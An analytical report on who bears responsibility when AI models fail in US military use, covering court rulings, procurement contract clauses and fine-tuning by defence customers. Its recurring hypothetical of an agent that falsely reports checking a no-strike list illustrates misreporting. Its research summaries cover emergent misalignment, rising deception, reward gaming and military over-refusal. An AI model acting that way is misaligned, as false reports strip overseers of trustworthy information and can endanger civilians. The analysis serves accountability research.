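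The courts disagreed about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. If both rulings stand, the department may treat openly declared limits as a security risk and exclude the supplier from its contractors' military work. It may not use the dispute over those limits to drive the company out of all federal business or to break up its private contracts. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The narrower exclusion would presumably cost less, but still enough to discourage a smaller developer from refusing anything.

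The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to companies that have better relations with the department. If OpenAI runs its own classifiers, as it says it does, it can deny a function more directly than Anthropic could. OpenAI agreed to the department's lawful-use term, which probably protects it for now. But if it and the department later disagreed about a blocked request, the secretary could cite the same broad definition against OpenAI.

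Neither ruling decides who answers when a model fails. The judges were considering whether the government could exclude a supplier because of what it might do, and nobody had asked them to award compensation or assign blame for past harm. Even the broad reading of section 4713 fits an alignment failure poorly. The agent in the earlier example reported checks on the no-strike list that it had not made, but no one had manipulated it to deny the officer anything. The department could perhaps designate the developer afterwards because it no longer trusted the company's training, but that would not help the patients in the clinic.

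In such a case, Lin's findings of fact may matter more than either court's view of the law. A developer could point out that it had no access to the deployed model, which the department had tested and chosen to install. The department could answer that the behaviour came from training that only the developer controlled. Both statements would be true, and the parties' contract might determine which one takes priority.

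## What procurement contracts say about responsibility

Outsiders can read very little of the contracts that would decide such a dispute. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Department of War, and The Intercept has obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, though the government removed many passages. The commercial terms for ordinary agencies buying AI are easier to find. Most of the readable text in the Pentagon agreements covers what the department may do with a model, with very little on how the model must behave or who pays if it fails to.

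### Three routes to a model

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that a supplier's rights depend largely on how the government buys. The most common route is to buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. The agency buys on the seller's usual terms, and the seller does not have to grant it wider rights than other customers get. Many agencies do not buy AI separately, because Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini comes as an upgrade to office software they already license. To change the AI terms, they would have to renegotiate the whole software deal.

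OpenAI's services agreement for government buyers, in the version the General Services Administration (GSA) approved on 30 April 2026, indicates what a buyer gets without negotiating. This agreement is separate from the Pentagon's classified deal. OpenAI warrants that the service will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. Otherwise it supplies the service "as is", without promising that the content will be accurate or that anyone will correct defects. The customer is "solely responsible" for using the outputs and for checking their accuracy. If an agent bought on these terms falsely reported that it had checked the no-strike list, the department would have to find a statement in the documentation that the agent's conduct contradicted to claim a breach of this warranty. That would be difficult if the documentation included a general warning that models make mistakes.

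OpenAI agrees to cover claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, but makes no similar promise about wrong answers. It also caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. An agency that paid $3 million in that period and lost $50 million through a faulty model could normally recover at most $3 million, and nothing for indirect losses. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, fraud, or death and injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. The exception for death and injury could matter a great deal in war, but the agency would still have to prove negligence, and OpenAI could point to the customer's duty to check the output.

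Audit rights are also limited. The customer may ask for an independent auditor's security report once a year, but that report would not cover how the model behaves. An agency can ask for stronger audit rights in its order form, which overrides the standard terms where the two conflict.

The Pentagon uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard purchasing rules, for research, prototypes and some production. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office at the time, announced the best-known of these agreements in July 2025. They were with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and each was worth up to $200 million. Such an agreement includes a warranty, an audit right or a disputes procedure only if the parties negotiated one.

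According to The Intercept, the four companies agreed to build prototypes and exchange information with the department. They would brief officials on their models' performance, and the department could supply test data from its own work. This could help both sides find faults early. But buyers expect prototypes to fail sometimes, and these prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on classified networks. The public does not know whether the companies made firmer promises at that point. The procurement database HigherGov shows that OpenAI's agreement now runs until June 2027. It lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, a hundredth of the announced figure, so even the price is hard to establish from public records.

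Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, and concluded that the firms tend to prefer negotiated contracts they can revise over contracts with fixed requirements. Revisable contracts suit a product that changes every few months, but they leave an investigator without a fixed requirement against which to measure a failure.

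Claude reached the Maven system by the third route, through an integrator. The department's contract is with Palantir, which has its own contract with Anthropic, the developer, so the department's protection depends on the terms of both. If an integrator promises the department a working system but buys the model "as is", the integrator bears the cost of a defect in the model. If the integrator also sells its system "as is", the department bears that cost. Palantir's terms with Anthropic are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applied to Claude.

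A buyer can close such gaps with flow-down clauses, which require a contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes mandatory clauses, already in nearly all federal contracts, that apply a section 4713 designation to anything a contractor uses to perform the work. These clauses exclude products, but a similar clause could require every company in the supply chain to pass on what it learns about a model's faults.

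### OpenAI's clauses, line by line

The text that OpenAI published on 28 February begins by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of those protocols, and the department could answer that its operational requirements come first. Tillipman notes that no public text settles which takes precedence if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, so it is unclear who would be in breach. Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman takes this to mean that the government tolerates the safeguards but is not bound by them.

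The next sentence bars the system from "independently" directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This forbids OpenAI's model from directing a weapon only if some other rule already requires a human to control it, and few rules do. As Warren points out, no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human *judgment*, a requirement officers can meet by deciding in advance where and when a weapon may operate. If the department approved a weapon to select and fire at targets on its own, the clause would probably allow OpenAI's model to direct it. The word "independently" narrows the ban further, because a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently.

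OpenAI could reply that the directive also requires operators to be able to switch off a weapon's functions, and that this is a form of control. That reading is possible, but the department would be the first to decide whether to accept it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* also found that Altman's announcement, which committed to "human responsibility for the use of force", was close to existing policy.

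The weapons sentence also bars the model from taking over other "high-stakes decisions", but again only where the same authorities already require human approval. OpenAI's public red line is broader because it rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems, whether or not any law requires human approval.

The next sentence is the only one in the published text about whether the technology works. It cites the directive and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so that they perform as intended in realistic conditions. It does not specify who must do the testing, which is the department's job under the directive, and it sets no standard for passing. The requirement probably does not cover an assistant that checks lists for a planning cell, because the directive does not cover it.

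For intelligence work, the February text requires that private information be handled in compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several statutes and directives. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Both phrases are weak, because monitoring under some internal rule is arguably constrained, and SiliconANGLE (2026) relays an Axios report that the reference to private information did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers.

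The March amendment fixed the second weakness. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. Brad Carson thought this went beyond current law if both sides acted in good faith. Playing an "evil" government lawyer, in remarks quoted by thezvi, he also suggested a way around it. Tracking and monitoring imply persistence, so a single query about who had a Samsung phone near a certain street in Tulsa on one day might be neither. He was also suspicious of the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", which seems weaker than a plain prohibition.

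The amendment's other main sentence bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman worried that this excuses incidental collection, and it could also excuse collection caused by the model itself. If OpenAI's model gathered more about Americans than the user wanted, as Anthropic feared Claude might, the department would not have broken the clause, because the user intended nothing improper. OpenAI would not have broken it either, because the clause restricts use and contains no promise about the model.

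OpenAI says the Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is probably the easiest to check because it depends on who holds an account rather than on why they use the services.

### Changes in the law, and remedies

OpenAI claims that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use must meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them. The published text gives this claim limited support. Only the directive has a version date, 25 January 2023, and it appears in the sentence about testing. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of the laws' names. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, which most naturally means the policy in force at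 the time.

Tillipman thinks the date on the directive suggests that the contract locks in that version, but that it isn't conclusive without the rest of the contract. thezvi also sees a case that the version is locked in, but is very confident that the surveillance paragraph does not preserve current law. If Hegseth replaces the directive, as Trump's June memorandum told him to, OpenAI could therefore argue that the 2023 testing standard still applies, but it would be much harder to argue that the old policy on human control does.

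The only remedy OpenAI names is termination, which it does not expect to need. The contract text still has some value, because a company usually cannot sue over other people's constitutional rights but can complain that a customer broke a promise. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it must give notice, allow the department time to correct a violation, or go through a disputes procedure before terminating.

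Termination also covers only one kind of breach, the department's misuse of the model. The published clauses don't specify what the department can claim if the model fails, though the unpublished ones may. According to thezvi, the department offered in negotiations with Anthropic to ensure human oversight and to "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but added "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole. Without those two words, the department would have accepted a clear duty to be able to stop a misbehaving model, and investigators could have asked whether it had met that duty.

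The disputed document that asked OpenAI to minimise refusals contains what might have been a measurable standard. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a list of deliverables that includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the language. The contract signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text, so OpenAI may well have duties to test its models for the department. However, the only quality the draft names is a low refusal rate, and an agent could do very well on that measure while reporting checks it never made.

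### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the department announced agreements to put eight companies' technology on networks for secret and more highly classified data. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Oracle, which was announced a few hours after the others. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose what it was paying. It described the permitted use only as "lawful operational use", according to the South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*.

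OpenAI and Google train models, Oracle mainly provides software and computing infrastructure, and Nvidia is best known for chips, so a single set of terms could hardly assign responsibility sensibly to all of them. Warren also asked in the letter whether OpenAI's language in May was the same as in February, and how xAI's February contract differed from the rest. These are good questions for an investigator too, because a unit that switches from one company's model to another's may unknowingly be switching to a different set of promises. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, judge that the newer deals appear to give the department more control over how it uses the models. If so, suppliers could reasonably ask it to accept more of the blame for that use.

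### Google's terms on oversight and veto

Google's agreement from late April is the best-known example of this exchange, but the contract is classified, and the public knows it only through a report by The Information, a technology news site. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* gives the fullest account of the wording. Under it, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or weapons that act autonomously. The clause ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

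A lawyer drafting a firm ban would have written "shall not". "Not intended for" may help the supplier defend itself after a failure, but it does not prevent the military from using the model that way. It is also unclear whether the last phrase, about appropriate oversight, applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate oversight. The text is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.

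Google also has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards, and quotes Alex Turner, then at DeepMind, calling the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

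Turner's description seems right about how far the arrangement limits the department. The arrangement is fairly coherent as a division of responsibility. If officials ask Google to switch off a filter and the model then produces something the filter would have caught, the officials made the decision that mattered. Google would still be responsible for what its training taught the model, and for any failure to warn officials what the filter had been catching. Proving any of this would require a dated record of each request and of Google's advice at the time. Nobody outside Google and the department knows whether the contract requires such a record.

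### The proposed federal clause

GSA's public draft clause on AI assigns duties to particular companies in the supply chain. The first version, from 6 March 2026, would have overridden a seller's own AI terms and given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. It would also have made the main contractor responsible for every company that provided or ran the model. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* adds that contractors would have had to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and that GSA could have tested the systems itself.

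After industry objected, GSA published a much narrower version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes. The clause would now cover only language models that process government data, and would exempt those built into common products such as word processors. The government could use the model only for the contract's purposes and only with its commercially available functions, so the model would presumably refuse the same requests as the commercial version. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) or trade secrets.

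The new version replaces the single responsible contractor with four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. A developer trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. In the Claude arrangement, Anthropic was roughly the developer, Amazon the operator, and Palantir both the integrator and the service provider. The new version describes the supply chain better than anything in the published Pentagon texts, but it does not cover soldiers who build their own agents, because they do an integrator's work without being anyone's subcontractor.

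The draft also requires models to be "truthful" and to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA took these requirements from an order against ideological bias, but an agent that claims to have finished a check it abandoned is not truthful, so the words might cover an alignment failure they were not written to address. The remedy is limited to the reasonable cost of removing the system, which a contractor would owe only if it had received written notice, failed to fix the problem and lost the contract for that reason. Under this provision, it would owe nothing for any harm the false report had caused.

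GSA took comments on the draft clause until 3 August. The app developers' association ACT (2026) welcomed the draft's narrower scope. GSA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final clause would apply to GSA's contracts and to agencies that order through them, not to the Pentagon's separately negotiated agreements.

### What a contract would need

A contract would need seven things to assign responsibility for an alignment failure, and the public texts mostly lack them. The table compares OpenAI's standard government terms with what is known of the Pentagon's agreements.

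| Term | What it should settle | OpenAI's standard government terms | Pentagon agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance specification | Which tasks the model must do, and how often it may fail | Public but weak: the service must match its documentation | Partly public: testing of autonomous systems, with no pass mark; other testing duties unknown |
| Disclosure of known failures | How soon the developer reports a fault found anywhere | Absent from the main agreement | Partly public: risk forecasts and performance briefings; any duty to report a specific defect is unknown |
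| Version control | Which version runs, and who approves a change | Public but weak: notice if an update materially reduces functions | Unknown |
| Incident reporting | What counts as misbehaviour, who must report it and to whom | Absent from the main agreement | Unknown |
| Logs | Who keeps prompts, outputs and actions, and for how long | Public: OpenAI normally deletes customer content within 30 days of the agreement ending | Unknown; OpenAI's "System Oversight" section is blacked out |
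| Investigation rights | Access to the developer's tests, records and staff | Public but narrow: a yearly security audit report | Unknown |
| Indemnity | Who pays when the model causes a loss | Public: intellectual property claims only | Unknown |

In the case of the no-strike list, these terms would resolve most of the questions about responsibility that philosophers and judges have found so hard. The specification might allow the agent to falsely report a completed check in at most one run out of ten thousand. Investigators could see from the logs that the agent lost its connection and carried on, and the developer could use the version record to reproduce the fault. Investigators could then ask whether the developer had already seen the same behaviour among its commercial customers and failed to disclose it.

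Developers can fairly object to the first term, because they cannot promise an error rate for a system that somebody else configures with instructions and data they may never see. Under a workable contract, the developer would promise results for a fixed version on agreed tests, the integrator would answer for the assembled system, and the department would answer for using it only on tested tasks. The department would also have to preserve evidence and let cleared investigators, perhaps including the developer's own staff, examine it, but the developer would not have to monitor a classified network.

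An indemnity has little value if the company behind it has neither insurance nor money. At a conference covered in IPWatchdog's *From ‘Sneaky AI’ to ‘Ontology’, What IP Attorneys Need to Know* (2026), a panellist named Curcio said that many AI companies struggle to get insurance because insurers do not yet understand the risks. Google could probably pay a large claim, but a young company such as Reflection might not survive one. Disclosure and logs cost far less than indemnities and would be useful even when nobody can pay.

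The department may be badly placed to demand any of this. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on Hegseth's January strategy, argues that "any lawful use" language shifts risk management to the government just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking its purchasing staff. Tillipman adds that commercial buying methods make it as hard for the government to obtain audit rights as for companies to enforce limits, and that suppliers who have seen how Anthropic was treated may sign whatever they are given. Suppliers afraid to negotiate are unlikely to point out that a contract has no procedure for reporting faults in their own models.

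Buyers elsewhere can start from the European Union's model clauses for public purchases of AI, which were revised in 2025. The clauses are voluntary and written for civilian bodies. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to provide technical documentation, build in automatic logging, meet agreed levels of accuracy, correct a system that falls short and cooperate with audits. These terms cover much of the table and are publicly available. A defence ministry could borrow them, though the EU's AI Act would not oblige it to, because the Act exempts purely military systems. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues more generally that states can use purchasing to turn legal aims into technical requirements before a system is built. The European clauses leave liability to the main contract, so a ministry that adopted them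 would still have to negotiate who pays.

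## How fine-tuning by defence customers shifts control

A developer can promise how a fixed version of its model will behave, but many defence customers want to change the model so that it knows their doctrine, writes in their house style and answers questions about killing people. They can do this by fine-tuning it on their own data, but the developer's test results then apply to the original model, which the customer no longer uses.

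### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes every answer from its parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. To fine-tune it, engineers collect example questions with the answers they want, and software adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. The effects are hard to confine because the model uses the same parameters to answer everything else.

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval leave the model's parameters unchanged. A prompt is an instruction sent with the question. In retrieval, software searches a document store and adds the relevant pages to the model's input. If an out-of-date document causes an error, an analyst can find it in the log and delete it from the store. Engineers can't delete a single learned error from a fine-tuned model in this way, but they can go back to the original model if someone kept a copy. LoRA, a fine-tuning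 technique that takes relatively little computing power, makes this easier because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters as they were.

A developer can also train a special version itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of public sector, who said in a press release that the company had custom-built the models using customers' feedback. Anthropic said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had passed the same safety tests as its other models. Because Anthropic did all the training, it could compare the special version with the ordinary one and could not blame anyone else for a fault in either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic still could not see how the model behaved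 on a classified network.

### Defense Llama

Two companies trained Defense Llama. Meta trained the underlying model, Llama 3, and published its parameters. Scale AI, a San Francisco data company, spent about a year turning it into a military model, which it released in November 2024. Dan Tadross, who led Scale's federal work, explained in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that Scale did this because ordinary models refused some questions about planning a war, even on classified networks. He said an officer whose model recommends a diplomatic solution in the middle of an exercise will "slam the laptop closed".

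Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) advertises a model for command-and-control platforms and decision-support systems. Scale trained it on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy, and taught it to write in the intelligence agencies' style.

Tadross demonstrated the effect of the training to DefenseScoop by asking which munition would destroy a hardened structure while sparing a civilian building nearby. Defense Llama gave a long answer, while a commercial model given the same question declined to answer. Later that month, The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts about an answer to a similar question in Scale's advertising. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found errors in the answer's descriptions of the bombs. He also said such advice would be "worthless" from a chatbot that knew only that the building was made of concrete.

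The demonstration may therefore have made Defense Llama look better than it was. The model that declined to answer might have been just as unreliable on bombs, but its refusal misled no one. If Scale's training removed the refusals without adding enough knowledge about bombs, it made a gap left by Meta's training dangerous. An officer who relied on the answer could fairly blame Scale first, because Scale had advertised the model for this kind of work.

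Scale described the project as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta was more than a distant supplier. Meta now also backs Scale. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's new contract with Scale, for sifting data and helping with decisions, is worth five times the previous one.

The department's general portal, GenAI.mil, opened with a military version of Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Vincent calls them "government-tuned". The label could mean anything from a standing instruction to new parameters. An investigator would need to know which, because a log can show a bad instruction but not what a model learned from bad training data.

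### Training on classified data

Models on classified networks have so far processed secret documents without being trained on them. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to train models on classified data. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, training would take place on copies of commercial models in a secure data centre, and the department would remain the sole owner of the data. Company staff would see secret material only in rare cases and with clearance. The Decoder adds that the department planned to try unclassified data first.

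It is unclear from these accounts whether company engineers or government staff would run the training. Engineers who can start a training run but cannot read the data would have trouble noticing if half the reports in it were wrong.

Training also makes secrets harder to separate. With retrieval, software can check an analyst's clearance before it gives the model a document. Training spreads information from all the documents through the same parameters, so a clearance check cannot block access to only some of it. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared one model, staff could receive information they were not cleared to see. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune (2026) that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant contains all of an agency's secrets.

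If a model fine-tuned on secrets from several compartments revealed a covert source in China to an analyst who works on Iraq, most of the responsibility would lie with the department, because it chose to put those secrets into one model. It could train a separate model for each compartment, but then it would have many more models to test.

### Refusals, and the cost of removing them

Measurements give some support to Tadross's complaint about refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, tested 31 public models and three military ones in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. Army veterans wrote 221 questions for the study that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe.

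| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b tuned for military work) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B with refusals reduced | 69.5% | 29.0% |

In the remaining cases the model evaded the question, returned nothing or lacked the knowledge to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8 per cent of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that separate filters caused these blanks, and a supplier could remove the filters fairly easily for a military customer.

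EdgeRunner tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for military work, but the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, refused requests almost exactly as often as the original. A customer therefore cannot assume that training on military material will replace the safety training a model inherits from its developer.

The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a model would refuse in ordinary work. On a different set of military questions, *ARMOR 2025* (2026) records refusal rates of at most 1.7 per cent. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions but scored 94.3 per cent for accuracy on ARMOR. The few refusals on ARMOR tended to be on high-stakes questions, such as when a soldier may open fire or how to treat detainees. Both studies tested public models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.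 Neither study tested Claude Gov.

FitzGerald and colleagues then altered EdgeRunner 20B's parameters directly to reduce its refusals. A version that answered 69.5 per cent of the veterans' questions lost an average of 2 per cent of its accuracy across ten military tests. A version that answered 93.1 per cent lost 14 per cent on average, and 24 per cent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers read some of the new mistakes and found that the reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, so an officer would have had no outward sign of the change.

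Someone asking about aircraft maintenance could therefore get worse answers because a colleague wanted fewer refusals about explosives. FitzGerald and colleagues would rather have a contractor do all the later stages of training itself and leave out the data that trains a model to refuse military questions. Their employer presumably hopes to sell such models, but the proposal would make responsibility easier to assign, because one contractor would have shaped most of the model's behaviour.

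### Side effects of narrow training

A loss of accuracy should show up in ordinary tests, but some changes are harder to find because they are unrelated to the subject of the training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples made it comply with dangerous requests it had previously refused. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less.

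Betley and colleagues reported a broader effect in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The tuned model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight selected questions that were not about programming, while the original model gave none. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recall in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the tuned model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

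The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. This suggests that a model learns partly from the intention its examples imply, although researchers still disagree about the cause. The finding matters for armed forces because, out of context, a plan to deceive or kill an enemy looks much like a plan to commit a crime. A customer that trains a model on such plans should probably include the orders and legal reviews that accompanied them.

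Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad advice and by rewarding them for gaming their tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering the model back towards honesty while it ran cut that rate by only about half.

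Domingues and colleagues compared models more systematically. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested each one before and after on up to 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the room left for an increase:

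score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved in half its answers before training and three quarters afterwards would score 0.5. On average, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may have been incompetence. Qwen may have scored so low because the training method reached less of its unusual architecture.

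When the researchers trained the models on the same questions with good answers, misbehaviour hardly increased. A ministry that trains on accurate doctrine may therefore have little to fear from this effect, provided it has actually checked the data.

But a short test can miss the damage. Models trained on insecure code or on one set of wrong mathematics had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues' study, which many researchers use. On the longer test, discrimination had risen by 0.18 after the insecure code and deception by 0.31 after the mathematics. Deception also rose more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets, although the models had already shown it in roughly half or more of the relevant answers before training. An army that used only the short test could approve a model that had become more likely to misreport its own work.

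### Who introduced the fault

Suppose a targeting unit fine-tunes a model on ten thousand of its old reports. All of them include a line confirming a check against the no-strike list, because staff never filed a report without one. The model learns to include this line in reports, so an agent running on it still writes the line after losing its connection to the list.

This looks exactly like the earlier example, in which the developer's training rewarded work that looked finished. The developer cannot examine the unit's secret reports, and the unit cannot examine the original training, which the developer keeps confidential, so each could sincerely suspect the other.

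The customer and the developer could both have contributed to a fine-tuned model's failure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A customer's data might therefore cause a fault in one developer's model and not in another's. A developer that knows its model reacts badly to fine-tuning should warn customers who plan to fine-tune it.

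The most useful test is to run the same evaluation on the original model and the tuned one. In this case, investigators could give both models two hundred invented targets, cut the connection halfway through and count the false reports over a thousand runs. If the tuned model made ninety false reports, the problem would be mostly due to fine-tuning if the original made only two, but the developer would have more to explain if the original made eighty.

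Investigators could then train a third model on the same reports, corrected to include examples of checks staff had not finished. Domingues and colleagues used a similar comparison to separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of training itself.

| Original model | Tuned on the unit's reports | Tuned on corrected reports | Most likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | The developer's training |
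| Rarely fails | Often fails | Rarely fails | The unit's data |
| Rarely fails | Often fails | Often fails | The tuning method, or a weakness in the original that tuning exposed |

The developer would not need to see the secret reports for any of this, because cleared government staff could run the developer's tests on the classified network and send back only the scores. But the unit would need to have saved the original model, the training data and a record of the settings before anything went wrong.

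Refusals make it harder to compare the original model with the tuned one. If the original declines a question and the tuned model answers it wrongly, testers who count only errors would attribute the mistake to fine-tuning, even if the original could not have answered correctly either. Testers should therefore count refusals separately and, where it is safe, rephrase the question so that the original answers it, to check whether it gets the answer right.

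Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, but a serious investigation would need several runs. They also cite research in which common remedies only hid the misalignment, and the models passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts. A developer testing on public data might never reproduce a context that exists only on a military network.

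### A civilian rule based on computing power

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has a developer's legal duties, but only for the modification.

Few defence customers would come near this threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes:

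6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, this fine-tuning adds 0.06 per cent of that. To pass one third of the original, the customer would need to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, more than 550 times as many.

Harmful changes can take far less computing. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples. If those averaged 500 tokens each, training the same model on them once would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is nearly two million times higher.

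The Commission had reasons to choose computing power. A company can calculate it before training, and the rule determines who must keep documentation, not who deserves blame. But a company below the threshold can change a model's behaviour substantially without becoming its provider, while the original developer's documents still describe the unmodified model. The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems may still apply to some of these companies.

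The AI Act's military exemption means the threshold would not bind a defence ministry. If ministries wrote their own rule, they would do better to base it on the model's behaviour. Any change to the parameters could require repeating the agreed tests, and whoever made the change would answer for any result that got worse. The rule would work regardless of how a court later treated the party that modified the product. It would also give customers a reason to test the original model before altering it.

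### Open-weight models

CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters. A military can therefore fine-tune such a model without asking permission, and the developer may never find out. Meta (2025) says that dozens of organisations use Llama in tools for American defence and intelligence, and that Amazon and Snowflake are helping to bring it to highly sensitive networks.

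The developer cannot run a safety stack on such a copy, replace a faulty version or see how the copy behaves. The customer decides whether to alter the model, what to test and when to stop using it, so most of the responsibility should move to the customer. The developer's training still matters, because a fine-tuned model can inherit refusals from it, as EdgeRunner 20B did.

Open weights can help investigators because the customer can keep the original model indefinitely and compare it with the tuned version years later, even if the developer has gone out of business. The developer of a closed model might have withdrawn the original by then. However, developers who publish a model's weights do not always publish its training data, so investigators might establish that a fault came from the developer without learning what caused it.

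EdgeRunner built another of its military models on Mistral Small 3.2, a model from a French developer. If an American unit then fine-tuned EdgeRunner's model on its own reports, three organisations in two countries would have shaped its behaviour. Investigators would need a copy of the model from each stage, and if one were missing, two organisations could end up blaming each other.

An open-weight developer's duties to its users depend partly on whether it invited them to use the model. Meta promotes Llama to American agencies for defence work, so it owes them a warning about faults. It probably has no such duty to the Chinese military researchers who used Llama against its terms.

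## What is known about model failures in military use

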